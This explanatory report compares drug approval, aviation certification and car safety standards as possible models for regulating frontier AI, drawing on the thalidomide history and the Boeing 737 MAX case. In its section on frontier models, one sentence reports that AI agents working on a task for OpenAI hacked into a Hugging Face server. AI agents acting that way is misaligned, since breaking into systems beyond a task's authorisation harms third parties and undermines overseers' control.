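# Drug approval and lighter safety standards as models for regulating frontier AI

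## What is being compared?

Governments protect people from dangerous products in several ways. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence and approved it. A carmaker can start selling its cars without prior approval once it declares that they meet federal safety standards. For about ten years, lawyers, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and company executives have proposed regulating AI in one or another of these ways. Many of the recent proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These proposals often have short names, such as "an FDA for AI", that don't specify who would have to do what, and when.

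### Frontier models and training compute

A developer first trains a general-purpose model on an enormous body of text, code and images. This training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts well what comes next in the data. Further training then rewards useful answers and correctly completed tasks. The resulting model can translate, write software, discuss a medical symptom and, as an "agent" with access to other programs, carry out long tasks with little supervision. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists the features that usually set frontier systems apart: many purposes, higher development costs, some capabilities that lend themselves to misuse, and risks that can spread through society. In this report, "release" means making a model available to people outside the company that built it, while "internal deployment" is the company's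 own use, which often starts earlier.

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers, and the usual yardstick is training compute, the amount of arithmetic that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

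A token is a word or a piece of a word in the training data. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and in about four more operations when the training program calculates how to adjust it. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is about six times the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk".

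The amount of compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models need a licence, but that the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing. He preferred a threshold based on capability, such as the ability to help create novel biological agents. That is closer to what people worry about, but someone has to test for the capability before the rule can apply.

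Such tests are difficult because developers choose a model's data and training goal, but its abilities come out of the training instead of being written in one by one. The problem is older than today's chatbots. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, recalls that IBM's quiz-playing system Watson once answered "Toronto" in a category on US cities, and that its programmers had several explanations and no way to tell which was right. Outsiders can also extend a model after release. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher who testified beside Altman, gave the example of Auto-GPT, a tool that other programmers built within a few weeks of OpenAI letting ChatGPT use plug-ins. It gave the model access to the internet and to source code. In 2026, according to the Financial Express article *'Same as pharma'*, a group of agents working on a task for OpenAI hacked into a server of Hugging Face,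 a company that hosts AI models.

A drug submitted for approval normally has an intended use and a manageable list of failure modes, or ways it can cause harm. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage. Many drugs strain the liver, researchers have studied the problem at length, and reviewers have standard measurements for it. The hardest question in the comparison is whether frontier models have failure modes that can be studied and measured in a similar way.

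### The vocabulary of safety rules

Regulation can act before harm (*ex ante*) or after it (*ex post*). For example, a city can inspect a restaurant kitchen before it opens, or a court can award damages to a diner who was poisoned there. Tutt wanted rules in advance for dangerous algorithms, because careful design and testing can prevent many harms and because he thought courts were too crude a means of keeping unsafe products off the market. Carpenter and Ezell instead draw the line at the regulator's authorization, so an order to change the warning label on an approved drug counts as *ex post* even if the drug has hurt nobody.

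A government can approve a product or license the company that makes it, and the AI debate often fails to distinguish the two. Under a licence alone, officials don't approve each product, just as they don't approve each journey a licensed driver makes. Drug regulation is mostly product approval, since regulators assess the molecule more than the firm. At the 2023 hearing, Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before AI products were widely deployed. Altman asked for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted each model to pass tests before deployment, which is close to product approval.

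Pre-market approval is a rule that a product may not be sold until a regulator has judged the evidence and approved it. Carpenter and Ezell call this "approval regulation". Under their definition, the regulator must make the firm run tests and then use the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Many governments require a fee or a form before a business opens, but that alone does not qualify. Some of what the FDA does also falls outside the definition. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the agency largely inspects food and does not generally approve it in advance, so a proposal for an "FDA-style" regime has to mean the way the FDA regulates drugs and devices.

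A safety standard is a requirement or method written in advance, against which somebody can check a product or a maker's process. Senator Lindsey Graham's example at the hearing was a ladder: standards exist for making one. A standard may prescribe the design, such as the spacing of the rungs, or the performance, such as the load the ladder must bear. Tutt sketched a performance standard for self-driving cars. With 95 per cent statistical confidence, the software would have to cause fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure he took from human driving in 2012. (Strictly, his wording was "involved in", which is tougher on the software, since it counts crashes that were someone else's fault.)

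A conformity assessment checks whether a product meets the required standard. For example, a laboratory may test a kettle against electrical safety rules, or the kettle's maker may do so where the law allows. The EU's AI Act requires such assessments before certain high-risk AI systems go into use. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the standards and sells it without prior consent. Income tax returns work similarly. The taxpayer declares the figures, and the tax authority usually accepts them but may audit them later.

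Liability is the duty to pay for harm. If the ladder breaks, the injured buyer can sue the company that made it. Unlike the other arrangements, liability needs no regulator, but the victim must be able to show what caused the injury. Countries usually combine these tools. A drug company can still be sued over a drug that the FDA has approved, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval coexists with liability and other forms of governance in many industries.

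### Five questions that separate safety regimes

The differences between regimes become easier to see with the same questions put to each:

1. Who writes the requirement? It may be a legislature, a regulator, an industry body or the maker itself.
2. What evidence does the maker owe? The answer runs from a signed declaration to years of experiments. Carpenter and Ezell locate the main cost of drug approval here, in the experiments, and not in the agency's decision.
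3. Who examines the evidence? Besides the regulator's staff, it may be a private laboratory, or employees of the maker who make findings on the regulator's behalf, a practice known as delegation.
4. What happens if the regulator says nothing? Silence can block a product or let it through. Under the US drug law of 1938, an application took effect after a fixed period unless the FDA objected. Since 1962 a drug has needed a positive decision.
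5. What can the regulator do after release? This covers post-market surveillance, the collection of reports of harm, together with any power to correct or withdraw the product.

The table covers US rules for three products. Rules differ in other countries. In the European Union, for example, an authority must approve a new type of car before it can be sold.

| | New drug | Airliner | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
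| Who writes the requirement? | Congress sets the test of safety and effectiveness; the FDA supplies the detail | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in airworthiness rules, with special conditions for novel features | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in federal safety standards |
| What evidence does the maker owe? | Animal tests, human trials in phases, manufacturing data | Analyses, ground tests and flight tests that show compliance with each rule | A declaration that the car complies |
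| Who examines it? | FDA reviewers | FAA staff and, by delegation, employees of the maker | Nobody outside the company before sale; NHTSA tests some cars later |
| What if the regulator says nothing? | No sale | No type certificate, so no delivery to airlines | The sale goes ahead |
| What can the regulator do after release? | Require label changes or new studies; withdraw approval | Order repairs and changes; ground the fleet | Order recalls; seek fines |

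The fourth row matters most for the AI debate. For drugs, Congress has "prohibited all marketing" until the FDA reviews and approves an application, as Daniel G. Aaron's *The Fall of FDA Review* (2023) puts it. But the airliner column has the same answer. A type certificate is the regulator's finding that an aircraft design meets the applicable airworthiness requirements, and a manufacturer cannot sell an airliner without one. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval regime for frontier models, cites both the FDA and the FAA as agencies that have used approval successfully. A 2023 paper on frontier AI by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), also lists air travel and drug manufacturing together as industries that need a government's permission.

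Aviation, like drug approval, requires the regulator's prior consent, so anyone who offers it as the "lighter" model has to say what else makes it lighter. It might be that aircraft designers can read most of the requirements before starting work, or that the regulator leaves much of the checking to people the manufacturer pays. Car regulation is lighter because it doesn't require prior consent, though it still has binding standards and the regulator can order recalls.

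A regime can be lighter than any of the three. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of the largest models to report certain test results to the government but gave no official the power to block a release. Without prior consent, a bad product can reach millions of users before any outsider has examined it. The risk of delegation is different, because the outsider's approval may rest on the judgment of the maker's own employees.

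### How the analogy reached AI policy

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, proposed a new federal agency for algorithms in a blog version of *An FDA For Algorithms* (2016) and made the full case in a 2017 law review article. The agency would approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms once their makers had shown them to be safe and effective for their intended use. It would sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they were and examine only the most opaque and dangerous, so most software would be exempt. It would also have less strict powers, such as setting standards and requiring disclosure. Much of Tutt's argument was historical. Congress gave the FDA its power of review in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than a hundred people, and he hoped lawmakers could act before a disaster this time. However, his worked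 examples were algorithms that each did one job: driving, trading shares or screening job applicants. "Safe and effective" is much easier to define for these than for a model that does all three.

The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 moved the analogy from law reviews to Congress and from single-purpose algorithms to models like GPT-4. Christina Montgomery of IBM objected at the hearing, telling senators that rules should apply to particular uses of AI and that existing regulators could enforce them. The same day a libertarian magazine published *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which blamed the FDA for the 12 to 15 years a drug takes to get from the laboratory to patients. That span includes the company's own research, so it overstates the regulator's share. In December the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) argued for FDA-style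 regulation and compared general-purpose models with the medical devices in the FDA's highest risk class. A month later Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, complained that the debate relied on "vague metaphors". Political interest then faded, and by July 2024 the AI Now Institute thought pre-market enforcement of any kind was a distant prospect. The comparison returned in 2026. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said having to convince a regulator, as drug companies must, was "the very least we should have for AI".

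## How does drug approval work?

A drug company has to satisfy the FDA before it tests a new compound on people and again before it sells the drug. Suppose a company has a compound that might prevent migraines.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

The company first tests the compound in cells and animals to learn what dose is poisonous, which organs it harms first, and whether it reaches the part of the body where it should act. The company does not need the FDA's permission for these tests, and it chooses to drop most compounds at this stage.

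To give the pill to people, the company files an Investigational New Drug application. This contains the animal results, details of manufacturing and the protocol, which is the written plan of the trial. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, a team that includes a doctor, a statistician and a chemist then has 30 days to review it. The team can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. Holds are rare, and reviewers more often send comments. If the 30 days pass without a hold, the trial can begin, so at this stage silence from the regulator lets the company proceed. (An independent ethics committee must also agree.)

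The trials come in three phases, which may overlap, according to the eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*. Phase 1 shows how the body handles the drug and what dose people can tolerate. The subjects are usually healthy, although cancer drugs are tested in patients with cancer. In phase 2, the company gives the pill to people who have migraines and gets a first real indication of whether it works. Phase 3 is large and long enough to measure the benefit properly, and it supplies most of the safety data. The FDA can put a phase 2 or 3 trial on hold if its plan is "clearly deficient in design". The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* defends this power against companies that wanted it removed.

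The participant numbers and trial lengths in this table come from the FDA. The other durations are rougher and come from Antidote's *From research studies to your pharmacy shelves*, a company's guide for patients.

| Stage | People | Typical length | What can stop the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animals | None | A year or more | Poisonous effects in animals |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Side effects at the doses needed |
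| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | No sign of benefit, or common side effects |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | No better than the comparison treatment, or less common harms |
| FDA review | No new subjects | 6 to 10 months | Weak evidence, or a factory that fails inspection |
| After approval | Everyone who takes it | As long as it is on sale | Harms that the trials missed |

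If phase 3 goes well, the company submits a New Drug Application with full reports of its studies. The FDA then has 60 days to decide whether to accept it for review, as the Hemophilia Federation of America's *What is a Drug, as Defined by the FDA?* explains. In February 2026, for example, the agency refused to review Moderna's application for a flu vaccine because it objected to the vaccine Moderna had used as a comparison. According to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*, the FDA reversed itself a week later, on condition that Moderna run a further study in older adults after approval.

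During the full review, FDA staff examine the evidence, inspect the factory and check the label. They then either approve the drug or send a "complete response letter" listing the deficiencies, which the company can answer with more data. The label sets out the approved use, the dose and the warnings. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for other conditions, but the company generally may not advertise it for them. When the FDA approves a migraine pill, it is therefore judging the pill as a treatment for migraines.

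The company's duties continue after the drug goes on sale. It must send the agency periodic safety updates because trials cannot predict all of a drug's effects, according to an FDA leaflet. The agency can withdraw approval if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective. Under the amended Act in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), it can also do so if the company refuses access to its records or fails to correct bad manufacturing after written notice.

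### Who has to prove what

The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bans unapproved drugs, which puts the burden of proof on the company. The FDA can refuse a drug without showing that it is harmful. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the grounds for refusal include tests that do not show the drug to be safe and "insufficient information" to tell whether it is.

To show that a drug works, the company must supply "substantial evidence", which the law defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will do what its label claims. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, adds that this evidence is necessary but not sufficient for approval. The drug must also be safe, and since all drugs have adverse effects,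 "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks for the use on the label. A drug that destroys bone marrow may pass this test as a treatment for leukaemia but would fail it as a treatment for migraines.

The burden of proof stays with the company after a drug is on the market. In a case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1973, a company sold products containing citrus bioflavonoid, a plant extract, under approvals from before 1962. It submitted no controlled studies of whether the products worked, and the FDA withdrew the approvals.

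### Thalidomide and the change from 1938 to 1962

The 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a drug was safe, but not that it was effective, and gave the FDA 60 days to object, according to the FDA's *1962 Drug Amendments* poster. If the FDA missed the deadline, the drug was in effect approved.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug, and doctors widely prescribed it for morning sickness (Clarke, *50 Years Ago*). The FDA assigned the application to Frances Oldham Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. It was only the second she had reviewed, and her supervisors expected no problems with a sleeping pill (WETA, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, 2026).

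Kelsey judged the safety data incomplete. Each time she told Merrell so, the company had to resubmit and the 60 days started again. Her early concern was nerve damage in adults, which a British doctor had reported, and only later did she ask about pregnancy. She first refused because the company had not shown that the drug was safe, not because she foresaw the birth defects. In 1961 doctors abroad connected thalidomide with babies born with shortened or missing limbs, and Merrell withdrew its application, according to Global Health NOW. The FDA cites an estimate of more than 10,000 affected children in 46 countries.

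A small number of American children were born with the same injuries because Merrell had sent thalidomide to doctors and asked them to try it on patients. Clarke notes that drug companies routinely did this with new medicines at the time.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been calling for stricter drug laws for years with little success. The thalidomide story gave his bill the support it needed, and President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. Companies now had to prove effectiveness as well as safety, and to report adverse events promptly. The FDA got 180 days for its review, and drugs were no longer approved automatically if it did not respond.

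Thalidomide is a much better argument for abolishing automatic approval than for requiring proof of effectiveness. The drug did work as a sedative, and FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey blocked it with safety powers the agency already had. But under automatic approval, a less persistent reviewer could have let it through by doing nothing.

### Why a randomised trial is strong evidence

Many people who take a new migraine pill will improve whether or not it works. Patients tend to join a trial when their migraines are at their worst, and some feel better because they expect to. The FDA's regulations therefore require a comparison that separates the drug's effect from these other causes.

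Suppose the company recruits 1,000 patients, and a computer assigns half of them at random to the pill and half to a dummy that looks the same. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, severity and everything else, including causes of migraine that nobody has discovered. If neither patients nor doctors know who is taking which pill, their hopes affect both groups equally. Any difference between the groups at the end then comes from the drug or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how often chance alone would produce one that large.

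The company also has to choose the main outcome beforehand, for example the number of days with migraine in the third month. Under the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing on a single outcome. If the company could measure 20 unrelated outcomes and report the best one, that chance would rise to about 40 per cent (1 − 0.975²⁰).

A well-designed trial can still fail in execution. For example, the FDA's 2026 draft describes a trial from which many patients drop out and another in which a side effect reveals who is getting the real drug. A statistically clear result may also be too small to matter to patients. Even a perfect trial shows only whether this pill, at this dose, improves this outcome in patients like these. That result remains useful after approval because the company keeps selling the same pill, though detecting rare harms is a separate problem.

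### One trial or two?

For decades the FDA usually asked for two successful trials. The reason was to confirm that the first result was not a fluke, and the arithmetic shows how much a second trial can add. Let *p* be the share of drugs entering final trials that really work, *α* the chance that a useless drug passes, and *w* the chance that a working drug passes. Then:

share of successes that are false = α(1 − p) / [α(1 − p) + wp]

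Suppose one drug in ten works, and that 2.5 per cent of useless drugs (*α*) and 90 per cent of working ones (*w*) pass a trial. A fifth of the drugs that pass are then useless. If each drug must pass two independent trials, the share falls to about 0.7 per cent. But if half of the drugs work, the share is under 3 per cent after a single trial. One trial is therefore much more convincing when scientists understand the disease and have good reason to expect the drug to work. The calculation for two trials assumes that they don't share a flaw, which is why the FDA suggests in its draft that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than an exact repeat.

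In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two trials, would become the default. Roughly 60 per cent of first-of-a-kind drugs approved over the previous five years had already rested on a single study, mostly for cancers and rare diseases, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, expected the policy to matter mainly for common diseases. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, objected in BioSpace's *It’s Official* (2026) that he had worked on drugs with "a great first study" that did less well in the second.

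The policy remains in place, at least on paper, after the resignation of its author, Makary. The draft guide that sets out the details appeared in June 2026 under an acting commissioner, and by December a second acting commissioner was taking over (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). Under the draft, a company with one trial generally needs either a "highly persuasive" result or strong supporting evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. The FDA may also demand a stricter threshold than 2.5 per cent when the prior evidence is weak.

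### Odds, time and cost

Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. The FDA's public guide estimates that about 70 per cent move on from phase 1, 33 per cent from phase 2 and 25 to 30 per cent from phase 3. Together, these rates leave 6 or 7 drugs out of every 100. *Clinical Trial Phases*, a page by the drug company AbbVie, gives rates of 63, 31 and 58 per cent for the three phases and 90 per cent for approval of the applications that follow, which leaves about 10 out of every 100. The estimates differ mainly for phase 3, so these figures can only narrow the overall success rate to roughly between one in sixteen and one in ten.

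Antidote estimates that discovery takes four to five years. Together with the stages in the table, the total is roughly 8 to 14 years, not counting any gaps between trials. The FDA's review usually takes less than a year of that.

Cost estimates differ far more. Makary and Prasad estimate that a pivotal trial, the kind that decides an application, costs $30 million to $150 million. The figures in public debate are much higher. In 2016, Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated that each approved drug cost about $2.6 billion, using confidential data from ten companies. In 2020, Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated a median of about $1 billion from public financial filings, many from smaller companies.

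The choice of companies explains part of the gap, and so does the choice between a median and an average, since a few very expensive drugs raise the average. Both totals include the cost of failures. A company that spends $140 million on each candidate and wins approval for one in ten has spent $1.4 billion per approved drug. Both also include the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. At the 10.5 per cent a year that DiMasi's team assumed, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as about $270 million. In their estimate, actual spending was about $1.4 billion and the rest was this forgone return. Regulation accounts for only part of each total, because a company with no regulator would still have to find a drug that works.

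### Deciding on less evidence

Because some patients with serious diseases cannot wait for a full trial, the FDA has offered accelerated approval since 1992. It lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit patients would notice, such as longer life. The company still needs substantial evidence that the drug affects the surrogate, but it remains uncertain whether that effect will lead to the benefit. The company then has to confirm the benefit in a further trial, as BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains.

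Drugs given accelerated approval sometimes fail their confirmatory trials, and the FDA can be slow to withdraw them. The agency gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw the approval until 2023.

For very rare diseases, even one randomised trial may be impossible. In November 2025 Makary introduced a "plausible mechanism" route for such cases, according to BioSpace's *FDA's latest rare disease framework seeks to prioritize consistency in flexibility*. Reviewers then have to rely largely on biological evidence, for example that a single faulty gene causes the disease and that the treatment corrects it.

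An emergency use authorisation is temporary and falls short of approval. After the health secretary declares an emergency, the FDA can authorise an unapproved product if it "may be effective", if its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and if there is no adequate approved alternative. The evidence behind these authorisations varies widely. The first Covid-19 vaccines had randomised trials with tens of thousands of people, although half of the participants had been followed for only about two months. In March 2020, the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for Covid-19 on very little evidence, and it revoked the authorisation in June.

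### Two routes for medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. Class III includes devices that sustain life or could cause serious injury, such as replacement heart valves. These normally need premarket approval, which requires the company to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, usually through clinical trials. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared general-purpose AI models with class III devices.

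Most class II devices, such as infusion pumps, take a lighter route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests are often enough. The FDA then "clears" the device, and the company may not sell it until that happens, so 510(k) still requires prior consent. (A new type of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate can take a third route, called De Novo.)

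The weakness of 510(k) is that the comparison is only as good as the predicate. A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, and small differences can add up over several generations. The chain may lead back to a device that was on sale before Congress introduced modern device review in 1976 and had never gone through a clinical trial.

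## How does aviation certification work, and is it lighter?

A manufacturer needs three approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before a new airliner can carry passengers: one for the design, one for the factory, and one for each aircraft that leaves it. The design approval, called the type certificate, takes most of the work.

### From application to first passengers

The company applies while it is still designing the aircraft. It then agrees with the FAA on the certification basis, the list of requirements that the aircraft has to meet. For an airliner, most of these come from the version of the FAA's Part 25 rules that applies on the date of the application. The rules cover wing strength, emergency exits, fuel tanks and more, and many were written in response to crashes. In 1996, for example, fuel vapour exploded in a tank of TWA Flight 800, killing all 230 people on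 board. The FAA later tightened its rules on what could ignite the vapour, and then required new tank designs to make the vapour less likely to burn.

If an aircraft has a feature that the existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for that design alone. It wrote them in 2007 for the large lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. In January 2013 the batteries on two 787s overheated within ten days of each other, and the FAA grounded the aircraft for three months. Boeing had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but both failures happened before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. Special conditions can extend the rules to a new technology, but someone still has to foresee how it will fail.

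The company and the FAA next agree on the means of compliance, which is how the company will show that it meets each requirement. This may be a calculation, a laboratory test, a simulator session or a test flight. The FAA publishes methods that it accepts, and a company may propose others. In one test, engineers bend a wing under one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. In another, volunteers have to evacuate a full cabin within 90 seconds through half of the exits. The company's pilots fly the aircraft first, and FAA pilots fly it once the results look satisfactory. When the evidence covers every requirement, the FAA issues the type certificate.

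A production certificate then confirms that the factory can build aircraft that match the approved design, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. In January 2024 a panel blew off an almost new Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight because four bolts were missing. The approved design included the bolts, so a better design review would not have prevented the accident.

### One in a billion

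The most general requirement is the system safety rule, 14 CFR 25.1309, which covers the equipment and systems on board. Engineers list each system's "failure conditions" and grade them by their effects. The worse the effect, the less likely the failure must be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guide to complying with the rule, gives the grades and probabilities in the table. The last column comes from DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software.

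| Grade | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) | Software level and number of objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D, 26 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C, 62 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B, 69 |
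| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A, 71 |

Regulators derived the last probability from accident records, with one arbitrary step. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. If new designs were to do no worse, all their systems together could cause one such accident in 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally:

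10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

If 5,000 airliners of one model each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the fleet will fly 375 million hours, and a failure condition exactly at the limit will probably never occur. No test programme can run for a billion hours, so the company has to calculate the probability of such a failure from the failure rates of individual parts. The FAA warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough, because its assumptions and data are uncertain. The rule therefore also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. This requirement is new to the American rule. The older wording, which LegalFix's *§ 25.1309* reproduces, required only that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable", although FAA guidance already discouraged single points of failure.

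The FAA exempts some equipment from the part of the rule that relies on probabilities. For escape equipment, it prescribes particular design features instead, because so many things can lead to an evacuation that nobody can calculate how often one will go wrong. It also recommends safety margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". These methods help regulators handle failures they cannot list, but they work best for physical parts that engineers can make stronger or duplicate.

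### From a jammed tail to a line of code

Pilots raise and lower an aircraft's nose mainly with the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail. If they lose all control of the nose, the aircraft will probably crash, so engineers grade this failure as catastrophic. Suppose that one control channel, with its own sensor, computer and hydraulic supply, fails once in 10,000 flight hours. If the channels fail independently, and all of them work at the start of a one-hour flight, the chance of losing all *n* channels is:

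(10⁻⁴)ⁿ

With two channels, the chance is one in 100 million, still ten times the limit. A third channel lowers it to one in a trillion, far below the limit.

The channels may not fail independently, however. In 1989 an engine in the tail of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems at once. More than 110 people died. Software can also make channels fail together, because three computers running the same program will produce the same error at the same moment. A program also doesn't wear out, so engineers have no failure rate to put into the formula.

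They instead control how the company writes and checks the program. Since the failure is catastrophic, the software has to meet Level A of DO-178C. For 30 of the 71 objectives at this level, someone other than the author must check the work. Programmers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements to find lines that serve none. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the instruction "move the tail if the flaps are up and the autopilot is off", the company needs at least three tests: one in which both conditions hold and the tail moves, and two in which a different condition fails each time and the tail stays still.

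Programmers who follow DO-178C can show that their code does what the requirements say. They cannot show that the requirements are right.

### Changing a certified design

Most new airliners are versions of old ones, so the manufacturer applies for an amended type certificate. It usually has to bring the parts it changes up to the current rules, while unchanged areas can often keep the old requirements. The FAA also allows exceptions where a current rule would add little safety or be impractical. The FAA's *How to Establish the Certification Basis for Changed Aeronautical Products* (2017) sets out the procedure.

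There is a good case for this leniency, because decades of safe flight are better evidence for a wing than any new test could supply. But it can also preserve outdated features. The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and the 737 MAX was its twelfth derivative, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Since 1982, new designs have commonly had a central display that helps pilots prioritize simultaneous warnings. Boeing argued that installing one on the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA agreed to an exception. This resembles the 510(k) route for medical devices, except that the first aircraft in the chain did go through full certification.

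### Control after delivery

Manufacturers and airlines must report certain failures to the FAA. Pilots and mechanics can also report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, and the FAA generally does not penalise them for unintentional mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft crashes in the United States. The board is independent of the FAA and can criticise its decisions, but it can only recommend changes. The FAA can make a repair, an inspection or a new pilot procedure compulsory through an airworthiness directive. In an emergency, it can ground every aircraft of a type within hours.

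### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a new fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put larger engines on the 737. The engines' size and position made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail, without any command from the pilots. At a meeting with the FAA in May 2012, only two lines in 482 slides mentioned MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing presented it as a minor change to an existing system, for use only at higher speeds.

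Boeing also had a commercial reason to play MCAS down. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if 737 pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older function, because a "new function" might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of them was an authorised representative, whose job was to check compliance on the FAA's behalf.

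In 2016 Boeing found that it needed MCAS at low speeds as well and let the software move the tail more than four times as far. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing did not submit certification documents about the change. FAA staff who took part in the flight tests knew about the change, but the agency's certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told investigators they did not, according to Courthouse News. Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

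MCAS acted on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing wrongly graded a false activation in normal flight as only "major", because it expected the crew to recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. The rule against single failures applies to catastrophic conditions, so this grade allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor, and it also determined how much scrutiny the system received. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee found no sign that any of the four authorised representatives who knew about the test had told the FAA.

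On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the MCAS software on Lion Air Flight 610 in Indonesia. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had the same problem the day before. On that flight, an extra pilot in the cockpit told the crew to switch off the motor that moved the tail, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned of it.

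The FAA responded with an emergency directive that reminded pilots of the procedure for an unexpected movement of the tail but did not mention MCAS. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

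The grounding lasted 20 months. The revised software compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot overpower the pilots, who now also train in a simulator. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation under its Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react during recertification.

### What went wrong in the approval

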